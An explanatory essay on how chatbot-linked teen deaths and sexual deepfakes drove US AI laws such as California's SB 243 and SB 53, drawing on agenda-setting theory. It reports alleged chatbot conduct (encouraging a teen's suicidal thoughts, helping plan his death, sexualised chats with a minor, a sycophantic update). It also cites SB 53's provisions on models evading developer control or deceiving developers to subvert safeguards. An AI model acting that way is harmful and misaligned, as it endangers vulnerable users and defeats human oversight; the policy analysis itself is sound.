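# How chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes set the agenda for AI law

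## Background: the incidents, the laws and the two kinds of risk

Many of the first American laws on artificial intelligence followed widely reported harms to particular people. One of the best-known cases is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a lawsuit in October 2024. She alleges in the complaint that his last exchange with a chatbot came moments before his death, as FOX 35 Orlando reported in *Character.AI lawsuit*. Her suit was the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

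A month before Setzer's death, sexually explicit AI-made images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on the social network X. NBC Washington reported more than 27 million views in 19 hours, and Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* reports 45 million for one post. Within a week, four senators from both parties introduced a bill that would let victims sue.

By the end of 2025 California had a law on chatbots and Congress had passed one on fake sexual images. Such laws are incident-driven, meaning that publicised incidents influenced their timing or content. A legislator who wanted to act on Setzer's death had a victim, a company and a product to write about, while one who worries that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon has no victim to call as a witness. Incident-driven lawmaking may neglect this second kind of risk, or it may supply the tools and allies that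 legislators will one day need to address it.

### Companion chatbots, sexual deepfakes and nudification tools

A companion chatbot sustains a humanlike relationship with its user. It usually has a name and a personality, and it picks up where the last conversation ended, whereas a customer-service bot answers a query and stops. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, cites a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot. The lawmakers who set out to restrict these products fear suicide most, but the paper also cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adult users credited a companion with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts.

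The statutes define companion chatbots differently. California's SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), covers AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. California's definition is slightly broader than that of New York's earlier law, which also refers to whether the chatbot remembers the user and starts conversations unprompted. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion, yet the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, blame it for his suicide in 2025. Because SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they can do, a company cannot avoid the law just by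 marketing its chatbot as a homework helper.

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. The word combines "deep learning", the technique behind the software, with "fake". Some tools generate a whole scene, while others, called nudification tools, start from a real photograph and "undress" the person in it. Using one takes no skill and only one ordinary picture, so the victim can as easily be a classmate as a celebrity. From 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, got similar results by posting a photograph and asking Grok to put the person in a bikini. A law on deepfakes can reach the person who posts the image and the site that hosts it, while a law on nudification tools reaches the company that makes the software.

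### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The AI industry uses "frontier" to describe the most capable models at a given time. To make the term measurable in law, California's legislature used the amount of computation that goes into training. Under SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

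Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, and it is becoming less accurate. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wants regulators to lower the threshold to 10^25, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). California's legislature expected the measure to become somewhat less accurate. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition by January 2027 and every year after that.

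Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. SB 53 puts numbers on this: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
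- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The summary in *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the casualty threshold and the types of conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires both.

SB 53 treats harm as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides in a hundred households, the total would pass the law's casualty threshold but would not count as a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's unsolved questions how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people or many deployments. Frontier laws are laws like SB 53 that place safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, mainly because of catastrophic risk.

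### Named victims and forecast disasters

Chatbot laws and frontier laws rest on different evidence. In September 2025 Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about the messages her son had received and the design choices she blamed for his death. The remedies she requested in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) included safety testing, crisis protocols, age checks and a ban on "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children, and each addressed something in her story. Her account is still one side of a dispute. The family later settled with Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms, as CBS News reported in *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

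Nobody can give that kind of testimony about a catastrophe that has not happened. In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature wrote of "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" for hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It pointed to an expert report from the governor's working group and to hearings on what the models can do. Most of the wider case for frontier laws similarly rests on tests in which researchers try to get a model to do something dangerous, expert judgement about where the trend leads, and near misses, meaning events that could have done great damage but did not.

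Near misses ought to be the strongest of these, since they are actual events rather than forecasts. But Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking them, although such tracking is routine in mature high-risk industries. The European Union's AI Act ties its "serious incident" reports to harm that has already occurred. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring developers to report some deception by their models even if no one is injured. The model must have deceived the developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception must materially raise catastrophic risk. Even so, a legislator comparing the two problems has to weigh deaths that have already happened against a probability that experts dispute.

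### How a bill becomes law, and how Washington can override it

In a US state, a legislator introduces a bill, committees hold hearings and amend it, both chambers vote, and the governor signs or vetoes the result. SB 243 was introduced in January 2025 and became law less than nine months later, on 13 October. The Assembly passed it 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate accepted the final text 33 to 3 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Wide margins like these can obscure earlier cuts to a bill. Legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits of companion chatbot operators from an earlier draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

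California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber but almost never does, so Governor Gavin Newsom has had a great deal of influence over both chatbot laws and frontier laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. When he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Newsom feared that it would amount to a total ban. In both fields he rejected the stricter bill and signed one that relies on disclosure and safety protocols.

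Congress follows the same outline, but a bill can fail at more points. The House and Senate must pass identical text, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and the president can veto. By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, won a unanimous committee vote that Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits to families' testimony. A bill approved in committee still has to pass both full chambers.

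A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can investigate and sue companies under existing consumer-protection law, without waiting for new legislation. In 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned technology companies that they would answer for their decisions on child safety, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware put OpenAI "on notice" about ChatGPT, as Nguyen, Meyer and Levine recount in *AI Companions & Harms to Children*. New statutes can add to these powers, as in California, where the attorney general enforces SB 53. They can also let injured people sue for themselves, and California's SB 243 allows them to claim at least $1,000 per violation.

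Preemption is a federal rule that overrides state laws on a subject or bars states from making them. States have written most of the American law on AI, so preempting it without a substantial federal replacement would leave little AI law in force. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft that September combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and federal authority to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

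### Timeline

- **October 2023:** Students in New Jersey and Texas use AI to make fake nude images of classmates.
- **January 2024:** Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X.
- **February 2024:** Sewell Setzer III dies; his mother sues Character.AI in October.
- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law.
- **May 2025:** The Take It Down Act, a federal law that covers sexual deepfakes, takes effect with the president's signature.
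- **September 2025:** Bereaved parents testify in the Senate; Newsom signs SB 53.
- **October 2025:** Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064.
- **June 2026:** A bipartisan House draft proposes three years of preemption.
- **September 2026:** Senate negotiators draft a bill with preemption and power to block unsafe models.
- **December 2026:** Anthropic discloses that most of its 2026 models fall below SB 53's computing threshold.

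### Two claims about incident-driven law

One claim is that incident-driven laws crowd out work on catastrophic risk. Legislative sessions are short and committees have few staff, so a week spent on companion chatbots leaves less time for a frontier AI bill. On this view, catastrophic risk suffers most because it has had no incident to prompt legislators to return to it, and a law passed after one would come too late.

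Supporting that claim requires evidence of both a loss and its cause. A frontier bill stalling while chatbot bills move would suggest a connection, but a sponsor or staff member's explanation that the chatbot bills took its place would be much stronger evidence. A bargain that gave up frontier laws in exchange for gains on child safety would also count. The White House was negotiating something close to this in June 2026, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). It offered the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital likenesses and federal age verification in return for blocking state AI laws.

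Frontier laws that pass in the same sessions as chatbot laws, with the same supporters, would count against crowding out. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart, so a legislature evidently has enough attention to pass both. It is harder to know what SB 53 would have contained in a year without chatbot deaths. The publicity around Garcia's lawsuit cannot explain the defeat of SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed that bill a month before she filed.

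The rival claim is that laws passed in response to incidents build regulatory capacity, meaning the legal powers, expert staff, auditors, reporting channels and coalitions a government can use to regulate AI. A state that has learned to collect reports from chatbot companies may find it easier to collect them from frontier developers, and parents who came to the capitol about one product may come back about another. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* describes growing common ground between advocates for children's online safety and people who work on AI safety. Some of the policy tools in the two fields are also similar. Nguyen and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections and independent auditors for child safety, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors.

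Resemblance is weak evidence for the claim, though. Better evidence would be cases where an office, a court ruling or a bloc of votes that first arose from chatbots or deepfakes was later used in work on catastrophic risk. California's chatbot law requires reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, while its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires them to the Office of Emergency Services, which is mild evidence against the claim. Frontier laws can also build capacity themselves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later regulation will need.

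Both claims could be true if a legislature spent a session on chatbots instead of frontier AI but kept the reporting system. Both could also be false, because general unease about AI might produce chatbot laws and frontier laws in the same year without either affecting the other. A timeline alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

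## How an event moves a problem up the legislative agenda

Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied why legislatures suddenly take up problems they have ignored for years. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, calls the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents". The main theories are based on oil spills, plane crashes and nuclear accidents, and they need some adjusting to apply to a teenager's conversations with a chatbot.

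### What makes an event a focusing event

John Kingdon, who popularized the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), used it for three things: a disaster or crisis, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland kept only the first. His definition, as restated in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), requires that the event be rare and harmful, that the harm fall on a particular place or community, and that policymakers learn of it at the same time as the public. Officials and companies often hear of a problem first and can decide how to respond, or whether to stay silent. They lose that advantage when the public learns of a spill from the evening news. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell how much attention one will attract until afterwards.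 He usually looks for effects over the following two years.

The Taylor Swift images fit this definition easily, since senators and the public saw the same story in the same week. Setzer's death fits it less well, because most people first heard of him nearly eight months later, when his mother sued. For a legislature, then, the focusing event was the lawsuit, and its date is the one to compare with a bill's.

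Kingdon also noticed that harm draws more attention when it is concentrated. Flying is safer than driving, but aviation produces more focusing events because a plane crash kills many people at once, while car accidents kill a few at a time. Two events close together have more effect than either alone, because the second makes the first look less like a fluke. Chatbot deaths are scattered like deaths from car accidents, since they happen one at a time and in private. When several bereaved parents testified at the same Senate hearing in September 2025, they brought separate deaths together in one public event.

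### Three streams and a policy window

An event alone does not produce a bill. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that Kingdon built his theory on a 1972 model of organisations in which problems, solutions and people looking for decisions to make exist separately and combine unpredictably. A solution may therefore exist before the problem it ends up solving.

Kingdon described three "streams". DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define the problem stream as the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream consists of ideas and proposals that people inside and outside government have developed. The political stream consists of political conditions that help or hinder an issue, such as the public mood. Policy entrepreneurs, who put time, energy and resources into getting a change adopted, can join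 all three streams during a short period called a policy window.

In Birkland's case studies, people offer many explanations of an event in the first days after it. Advocates present it as proof that existing policy failed, and argue that their own proposal would have prevented or reduced the harm. Opponents try to delay action until the alarm fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer. Most proposals fail, often for reasons that have little to do with the event. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, commentators blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, largely because the Constitution left it little power over entertainment or local schools.

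The proposals that survive may predate the event. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, long before the official commission issued its 2004 final report on what went wrong. According to Birkland, the political right had already wanted many, if not most, of the act's provisions.

The weakness of Kingdon's framework is that once a law has passed, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that came together beforehand. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles applying the framework between 2014 and 2022, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use its vocabulary without agreeing on definitions. The framework is a good guide to where to look for causes, but finding all three streams does not prove that the event helped cause the law to pass.

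### Long stability broken by bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied decades of American policy and found long periods of near standstill interrupted by large, sudden changes, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. A government can attend to only a few issues at once, so it leaves most issues to groups of specialists working out of public view. When a single interest dominates such a group, it has a "policy monopoly", which a favourable public image helps to protect. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of civilian nuclear power, which had a policy monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

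In quiet periods, pressure for change meets resistance and fades, a pattern called negative feedback. Bursts of change involve positive feedback. Press coverage leads to hearings, hearings give the press more to cover, and politicians new to the issue want to get involved. Something like this happened with crime in the United States in the late 1960s. News coverage, public concern and congressional hearings peaked together, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which of the three trends was the primary cause.

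A small event can trigger a large policy change when pressure has already built up. Policy has been compared to a pile of sand onto which someone drops one grain at a time. Most grains have little effect, then one sets off a landslide and gets the credit, although the slope was already steep. AI law had changed in minor ways before the chatbot cases. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, attribute several early measures to high-profile incidents involving discrimination, opacity or surveillance, including a law on AI in job interviews and a Californian law requiring bots to identify themselves.

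Two other parts of the theory matter for the dispute over incident-driven law. The first is that campaigners blocked in Congress can go to the states, and vice versa. The second is that the institutions created during a burst often outlast the public's interest, which is the main theoretical support for the claim that incident-driven laws build regulatory capacity. But Stix and Maas expect AI policy to become more rigid as public perceptions and interests settle, so a poor early definition of the problem may last as long as the institutions do.

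### Why one case moves people more than a statistic

All these theories assume that a vivid case has more influence than a rate or a forecast. Psychologists have tested this assumption and found mixed results.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of them famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The shortcut often works, because common things are usually easier to remember. It fails badly for a harm that has never happened, because people have no examples to remember, however likely the harm is.

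Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein extended the idea from individuals to whole societies in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In an availability cascade, talk about a risk makes it easier to recall, so more people think it is serious and talk about it. Some join in because they know little and take other people's alarm as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem indifferent to a child's death. Kuran and Sunstein's best-known case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside buried chemical waste. They argue that the alarm there went well beyond the evidence of harm and still helped to produce the federal Superfund law of 1980. The California Assembly's lopsided vote on SB 243 fits their theory, but it isn't evidence of a cascade, because genuine agreement would produce the same result.

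A third body of research concerns the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more help to one known person than to many anonymous ones. In the most cited experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (*Sympathy and Callousness*, 2007) paid students five dollars to fill in a survey and then gave them a charity appeal. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read figures on food shortages affecting millions of Africans. The first group gave $2.83 on average and the second $1.17. When the researchers explained the effect to people beforehand, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts from those who read the figures barely changed. In a further study, adding the statistics to Rokia's story also reduced donations, from $2.38 to $1.43.

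Later studies have found much weaker evidence. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05 between having an identified victim and helping, which explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed those data in 2023 and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also repeated the Rokia experiment with about a thousand people and found no effect. Their participants were giving imaginary money, though, so the replication does not settle what people do with real money.

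A named victim is useful in politics in ways that a donation experiment doesn't measure. The victim or the family can sue, which may bring internal company documents to light. They can also testify, give a reporter a story with a beginning and an end, and return to the capitol the following year if the bill fails. None of this requires a legislator to feel more pity for one person than for a million, and it would be a mistake to explain chatbot laws by an innate human tendency to do so.

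### What the chatbot and deepfake cases had

| Feature | Chatbot deaths | Sexual deepfakes | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named, sympathetic victim | Teenagers such as Setzer and Raine | Taylor Swift, schoolgirls | Usually nobody yet |
| Company to blame | Character.AI, OpenAI | Sometimes a platform or toolmaker; often only an anonymous poster | A whole industry, for something that may happen |
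| Record a layperson can read | Chat transcripts | The images, or reports of them | Test results and technical reports |
| Witness | Bereaved parents | The victims themselves | Scientists, former employees |
| Existing law to adapt | Age checks and safety duties from social-media bills | Laws on intimate images and on removing content | Little that deals with AI models |

The row on blame needs a qualification, because a known culprit may matter less for getting a bill started than for deciding whom the bill will regulate. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. In 9.4% of them, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, and four-fifths of those cases involved deepfakes. Cases with no known culprit made up 29% of the 48 incidents for which the database's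 editors had recorded a response, about three times their share of the whole, and they prompted the strongest demands for legislation. Richards and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that victims asked for a new law because they had nobody to hold responsible and no existing law to rely on. Garcia, by contrast, had a company to sue. The sample is small, however, and depends on what newspapers chose to cover.

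The image itself does not have to be public either. In the New Jersey school case of 2023, the police recovered none of the fake nudes, but a 14-year-old student and her mother still took the matter to lawmakers in Washington. Their account served the same purpose as a transcript in a chatbot case.

Catastrophic risk is weakest on the first row, which explains much of the rest. Opponents of strong safety rules argue from the absence of victims. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) reports one version of the argument, that nobody has seen the catastrophes researchers predict, so there are no statistics on which to base a law. If legislatures accept that standard, they can act on a catastrophic risk only after the first catastrophe.

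People can interpret a near miss as a warning or as evidence that the safeguards worked. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. Birkland compared the congressional hearings that followed with those after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Oil companies became less willing to appear before Congress after the spill. The nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss its accident, because it could argue that the layers of backup systems had worked as designed. An AI developer that catches a model behaving dangerously can similarly argue, perhaps correctly, that its safety tests worked.

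### Events that advocates help to make

The main objection to this explanation is that it ignores how incidents become prominent. Far more people are harmed than become well known for it. Advocates, lawyers and journalists choose which cases to publicize, decide which details to publish and tell legislators what the cases mean. If so, the event is partly a product of the campaign, and it makes little sense to say that the event caused the law.

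*AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes an example from September 2020, when a Twitter user tested how the site's software cropped pictures for previews. He posted two very long images, each with Barack Obama at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other. Both times the software kept McConnell and cropped out Obama. Thousands of people saw the result, others tried it with their own pairs of faces and with characters from *The Simpsons*, and Twitter soon dropped the software.

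Shaffer Shane identifies three conditions for this kind of success. People shared the pictures through their own networks until journalists picked them up. The test had a simple format that anyone could copy. And it left a record that kept its meaning out of context, so a screenshot in a newspaper still looked like evidence of racism.

The last condition helps explain the influence of chatbot transcripts. A few lines from a chatbot to a suicidal boy are shocking in a headline, even without the months of conversation around them. But in a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers usually choose those lines. The public requests to Grok for bikini pictures also met the second condition, because any user could repeat the request and see the result.

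The objection is partly right, and it also explains why some harms draw little response. Richards and colleagues found very little recorded response to harms from AI that governments used, although those harms included wrongful arrests. But the objection goes too far if it reduces the event to publicity. Birkland counts only events that the main players cannot plan in advance, which rules out a protest march. Advocates often have proposals ready for years and get nowhere until something happens that they did not arrange. Even the Twitter user, who staged his test, could not control which face the software would choose. Campaigns mainly influence what a law contains, while events mainly influence when it can pass.

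### How to tell whether an event caused a law

That distinction suggests a four-part test, and American oil-spill law is a good case to try it on. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the president signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

**Dates of introduction.** If a bill was already moving before an event, the event cannot be why the bill exists, though it may be why it passed. Dates can also show that a change came before the event credited with it. Baumgartner and Jones found that civilian nuclear power in the United States was practically dead as an option by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe ended its growth.

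Sponsors have good reason to mention a famous victim even if they drafted the bill long before the event, so their speeches are weak evidence that the event prompted it. After the New Jersey school case, for instance, two members of Congress reintroduced a deepfake bill, so the original proposal was not a response to that case. A provision that makes sense only in light of the event is much stronger evidence. For example, the Oil Pollution Act bars any tanker that spilled more than a million gallons after 22 March 1989 from Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez ran aground on 24 March.

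If similar bills had repeatedly failed and one passed soon after the event, the event is probably why it passed, unless an election or a change of leadership came in between. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for well over a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws.

Several states had their own oil-spill laws long before the Exxon Valdez spill, and Virginia and California passed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019, more than four years before the Swift images. Such laws show that legislators could see the problem without that particular event. Laws passed after an event are weaker evidence of this, because a state with no victim of its own may still be reacting to a victim elsewhere. Birkland notes, for example, that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan reopened debates in the United States and Europe.

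On this evidence, the Exxon Valdez spill explains when Congress acted and a little of what it wrote, but not where the idea of a federal liability law came from. Many of the AI statutes may have a similar history. The hardest cases will be those where several incidents, lawsuits and news reports followed one another within months, as with crime in the 1960s. In those cases, we can claim at most that a particular event contributed.

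The choice of cases also matters, because a researcher who starts with a list of statutes and looks back for a victim is likely to find one. Birkland insists that an event does not guarantee change, and he suggests that repeated mass shootings in the United States may have made defenders of existing gun laws more resistant to it. A fair test of whether incidents drive legislation therefore has to include the chatbot deaths and deepfakes that made headlines but led to no law.

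## From chatbot-linked deaths to chatbot laws

Two lawsuits did the most to bring chatbots to American legislators' attention. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google on 22 October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son, Adam. California passed a law after each suit, and the second law carries Adam Raine's name. But a sponsor can add a name at the end of the legislative process, and the bill texts, committee papers and dates show that each case contributed in a more complicated way.

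### Garcia's lawsuit and SB 243

Garcia alleged that Character.AI built its product to hook children, that a chatbot drew her son into sexualised conversations, and that it gave him no real help when he wrote about suicide. The company expressed sorrow at his death, announced new safety features and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed without deciding whether they were true. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families from Colorado, New York and Texas.

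Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from the San Diego area, introduced California's SB 243 on 30 January 2025, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025). That was 100 days after Garcia sued.

Committee staff in California write an analysis of each bill before its hearing, which includes a statement of purpose from the bill's author. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), written for a hearing on 8 April, discusses Setzer's case in both the author's statement and the staff's analysis. Padilla wrote that it "became evident" how dangerous companion chatbots could be for children when a teenager in Florida ended his life. The staff wrote that several high-profile incidents had made action more urgent, and quoted long passages from press reports of Garcia's complaint.

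But the staff began with two documents from August 2024, more than two months before Garcia sued. One was a magazine article in which two researchers warned of "addictive intelligence". The other was OpenAI's own report on its GPT-4o model, which raised the possibility that users would come to rely on the model emotionally. The staff then cited Setzer and a 17-year-old Texan with autism as proof that the concern was "not just hypothetical". The Texan's family alleges that Character.AI's bots encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his parents. The lawsuits gave legislators a reason to take up a problem that specialists had already described.

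Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. On 8 July 2025 she appeared with Padilla at a press conference in Sacramento, where she told reporters that the chatbot had never referred her son to a crisis line or broken character to tell him it was AI. StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* (2025) describes the bill as partly inspired by his death. At that point the bill required operators to refer suicidal users to a crisis service and to remind all users, at the start and every three hours, that they were talking to a machine.

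These two duties are the clearest sign in the text that Setzer's case influenced the bill, but they don't prove it, since anyone drafting a law about chatbots and suicide would probably have thought of a crisis line. Another of the proposal's main duties was for operators to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines and social media also use. The idea for this duty was around before anyone had heard of Setzer. California already had a law against addictive feeds for children, and the state's paediatricians wrote in support of SB 243 that companies had long used such rewards in other digital products.

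### Deaths that came earlier

At least one other person had died after long conversations with a chatbot before Setzer did. *Companion chatbots* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 8 July, also covers a Belgian father of two who took his own life after weeks of discussing climate change with a chatbot called Eliza. The press published his widow's account in March 2023. No American state passed a companion-chatbot law in 2023 or 2024.

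Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her parents also blame Character.AI, but they did not sue until mid-September 2025, days after SB 243 had passed. Legislators had not heard of her death, so it could not have influenced them. The Belgian case was public but had little effect in the United States, perhaps because the victim was an adult in another country and nobody had sued an American company. Garcia's suit, by contrast, involved a child and a defendant based in California, and Garcia was willing to travel to the capitol.

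Accounts of such cases can also change as advocates repeat them. The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told the Assembly committee in a letter of support that a teenager had tried to kill his parents. The news reports on the Texan boy in the same analysis describe a chatbot message that expressed sympathy for children who kill abusive parents, but they mention no attempt.

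### Why the bill already covered ChatGPT

The main industry objection to SB 243 was that it defined companion chatbots too broadly. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and several allies asked whether a program that conducts mock job interviews would be meeting a user's "social needs". They argued that people are much less likely to mistake a general-purpose assistant for a person than an invented character. They also opposed letting individuals sue, because a missed three-hour reminder could then expose a company to damages.

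The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that confusion was irrelevant, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is software. Its staff cited a newspaper profile of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT, and an update that OpenAI had withdrawn after four days because it made the chatbot too flattering. They concluded that the bill had to include general-purpose models.

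The committee wrote this seven weeks before the Raines sued, so Adam Raine's case cannot be the reason SB 243 covers ChatGPT. It recognized the risk based on smaller incidents, most of which involved no death.

### The Raine lawsuit and the end of the 2025 session

Adam Raine died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it attributed the harm to misuse of its product and argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

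The suit came less than three weeks before the end of California's legislative year. Senator Steve Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case, according to his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. The Senate had first approved SB 243 by 28 votes to 5. On 11 September it approved the final version by 33 to 3.

The bill had also become weaker by the time it won the extra votes. BillSponsor lists only one set of amendments after the July hearing, dated 4 September, nine days after the Raines sued. Legislators removed the outside audits and the ban on unpredictable rewards. Break reminders now go only to users the operator knows are minors, and adults are told that they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. Some of the additional senators may have supported the bill because of Adam Raine,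 and others because it required less of companies. It already had 28 votes, so it would probably have passed the Senate anyway.

The Raine case may have helped the bill pass, but it did not make the bill stronger. There is better evidence that the Setzer case led to the law. Padilla introduced SB 243 soon after that lawsuit, cited Setzer's death in his statement of purpose and campaigned with the boy's mother.

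### New York's earlier law

New York enacted a law on AI companions five months before California enacted SB 243, which Padilla's office called the first law of its kind in the nation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law on 9 May 2025 as part of the state budget, and it took effect that November, about two months before California's. It requires operators of AI companions to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to a crisis service, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

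The reason New York acted is harder to establish. Hochul proposed the measure early in 2025, in the months after Garcia's suit, and its duties resemble the ones Garcia would later ask for in Sacramento. But it passed inside a budget bill, without an author's statement like the one that ties SB 243 to Setzer. The timing makes the lawsuit a plausible cause, but there is no stronger evidence. New York's law does show that a legislature could require crisis referrals and reminders without California's hearings or the Raine case.

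### Meta's leaked rules and the response in Washington

The third event of 2025 came on 14 August, when Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which treated "romantic or sensual" conversations with children as acceptable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The leak does not fit the usual definition of a focusing event, since it exposed a company's decision rather than a sudden harm. That made it politically useful, because Meta could not dismiss its own written policy as a malfunction or as misuse by a customer. A month later, Garcia used the same phrase when she asked the Senate to ban "romantic or sensual" output for children.

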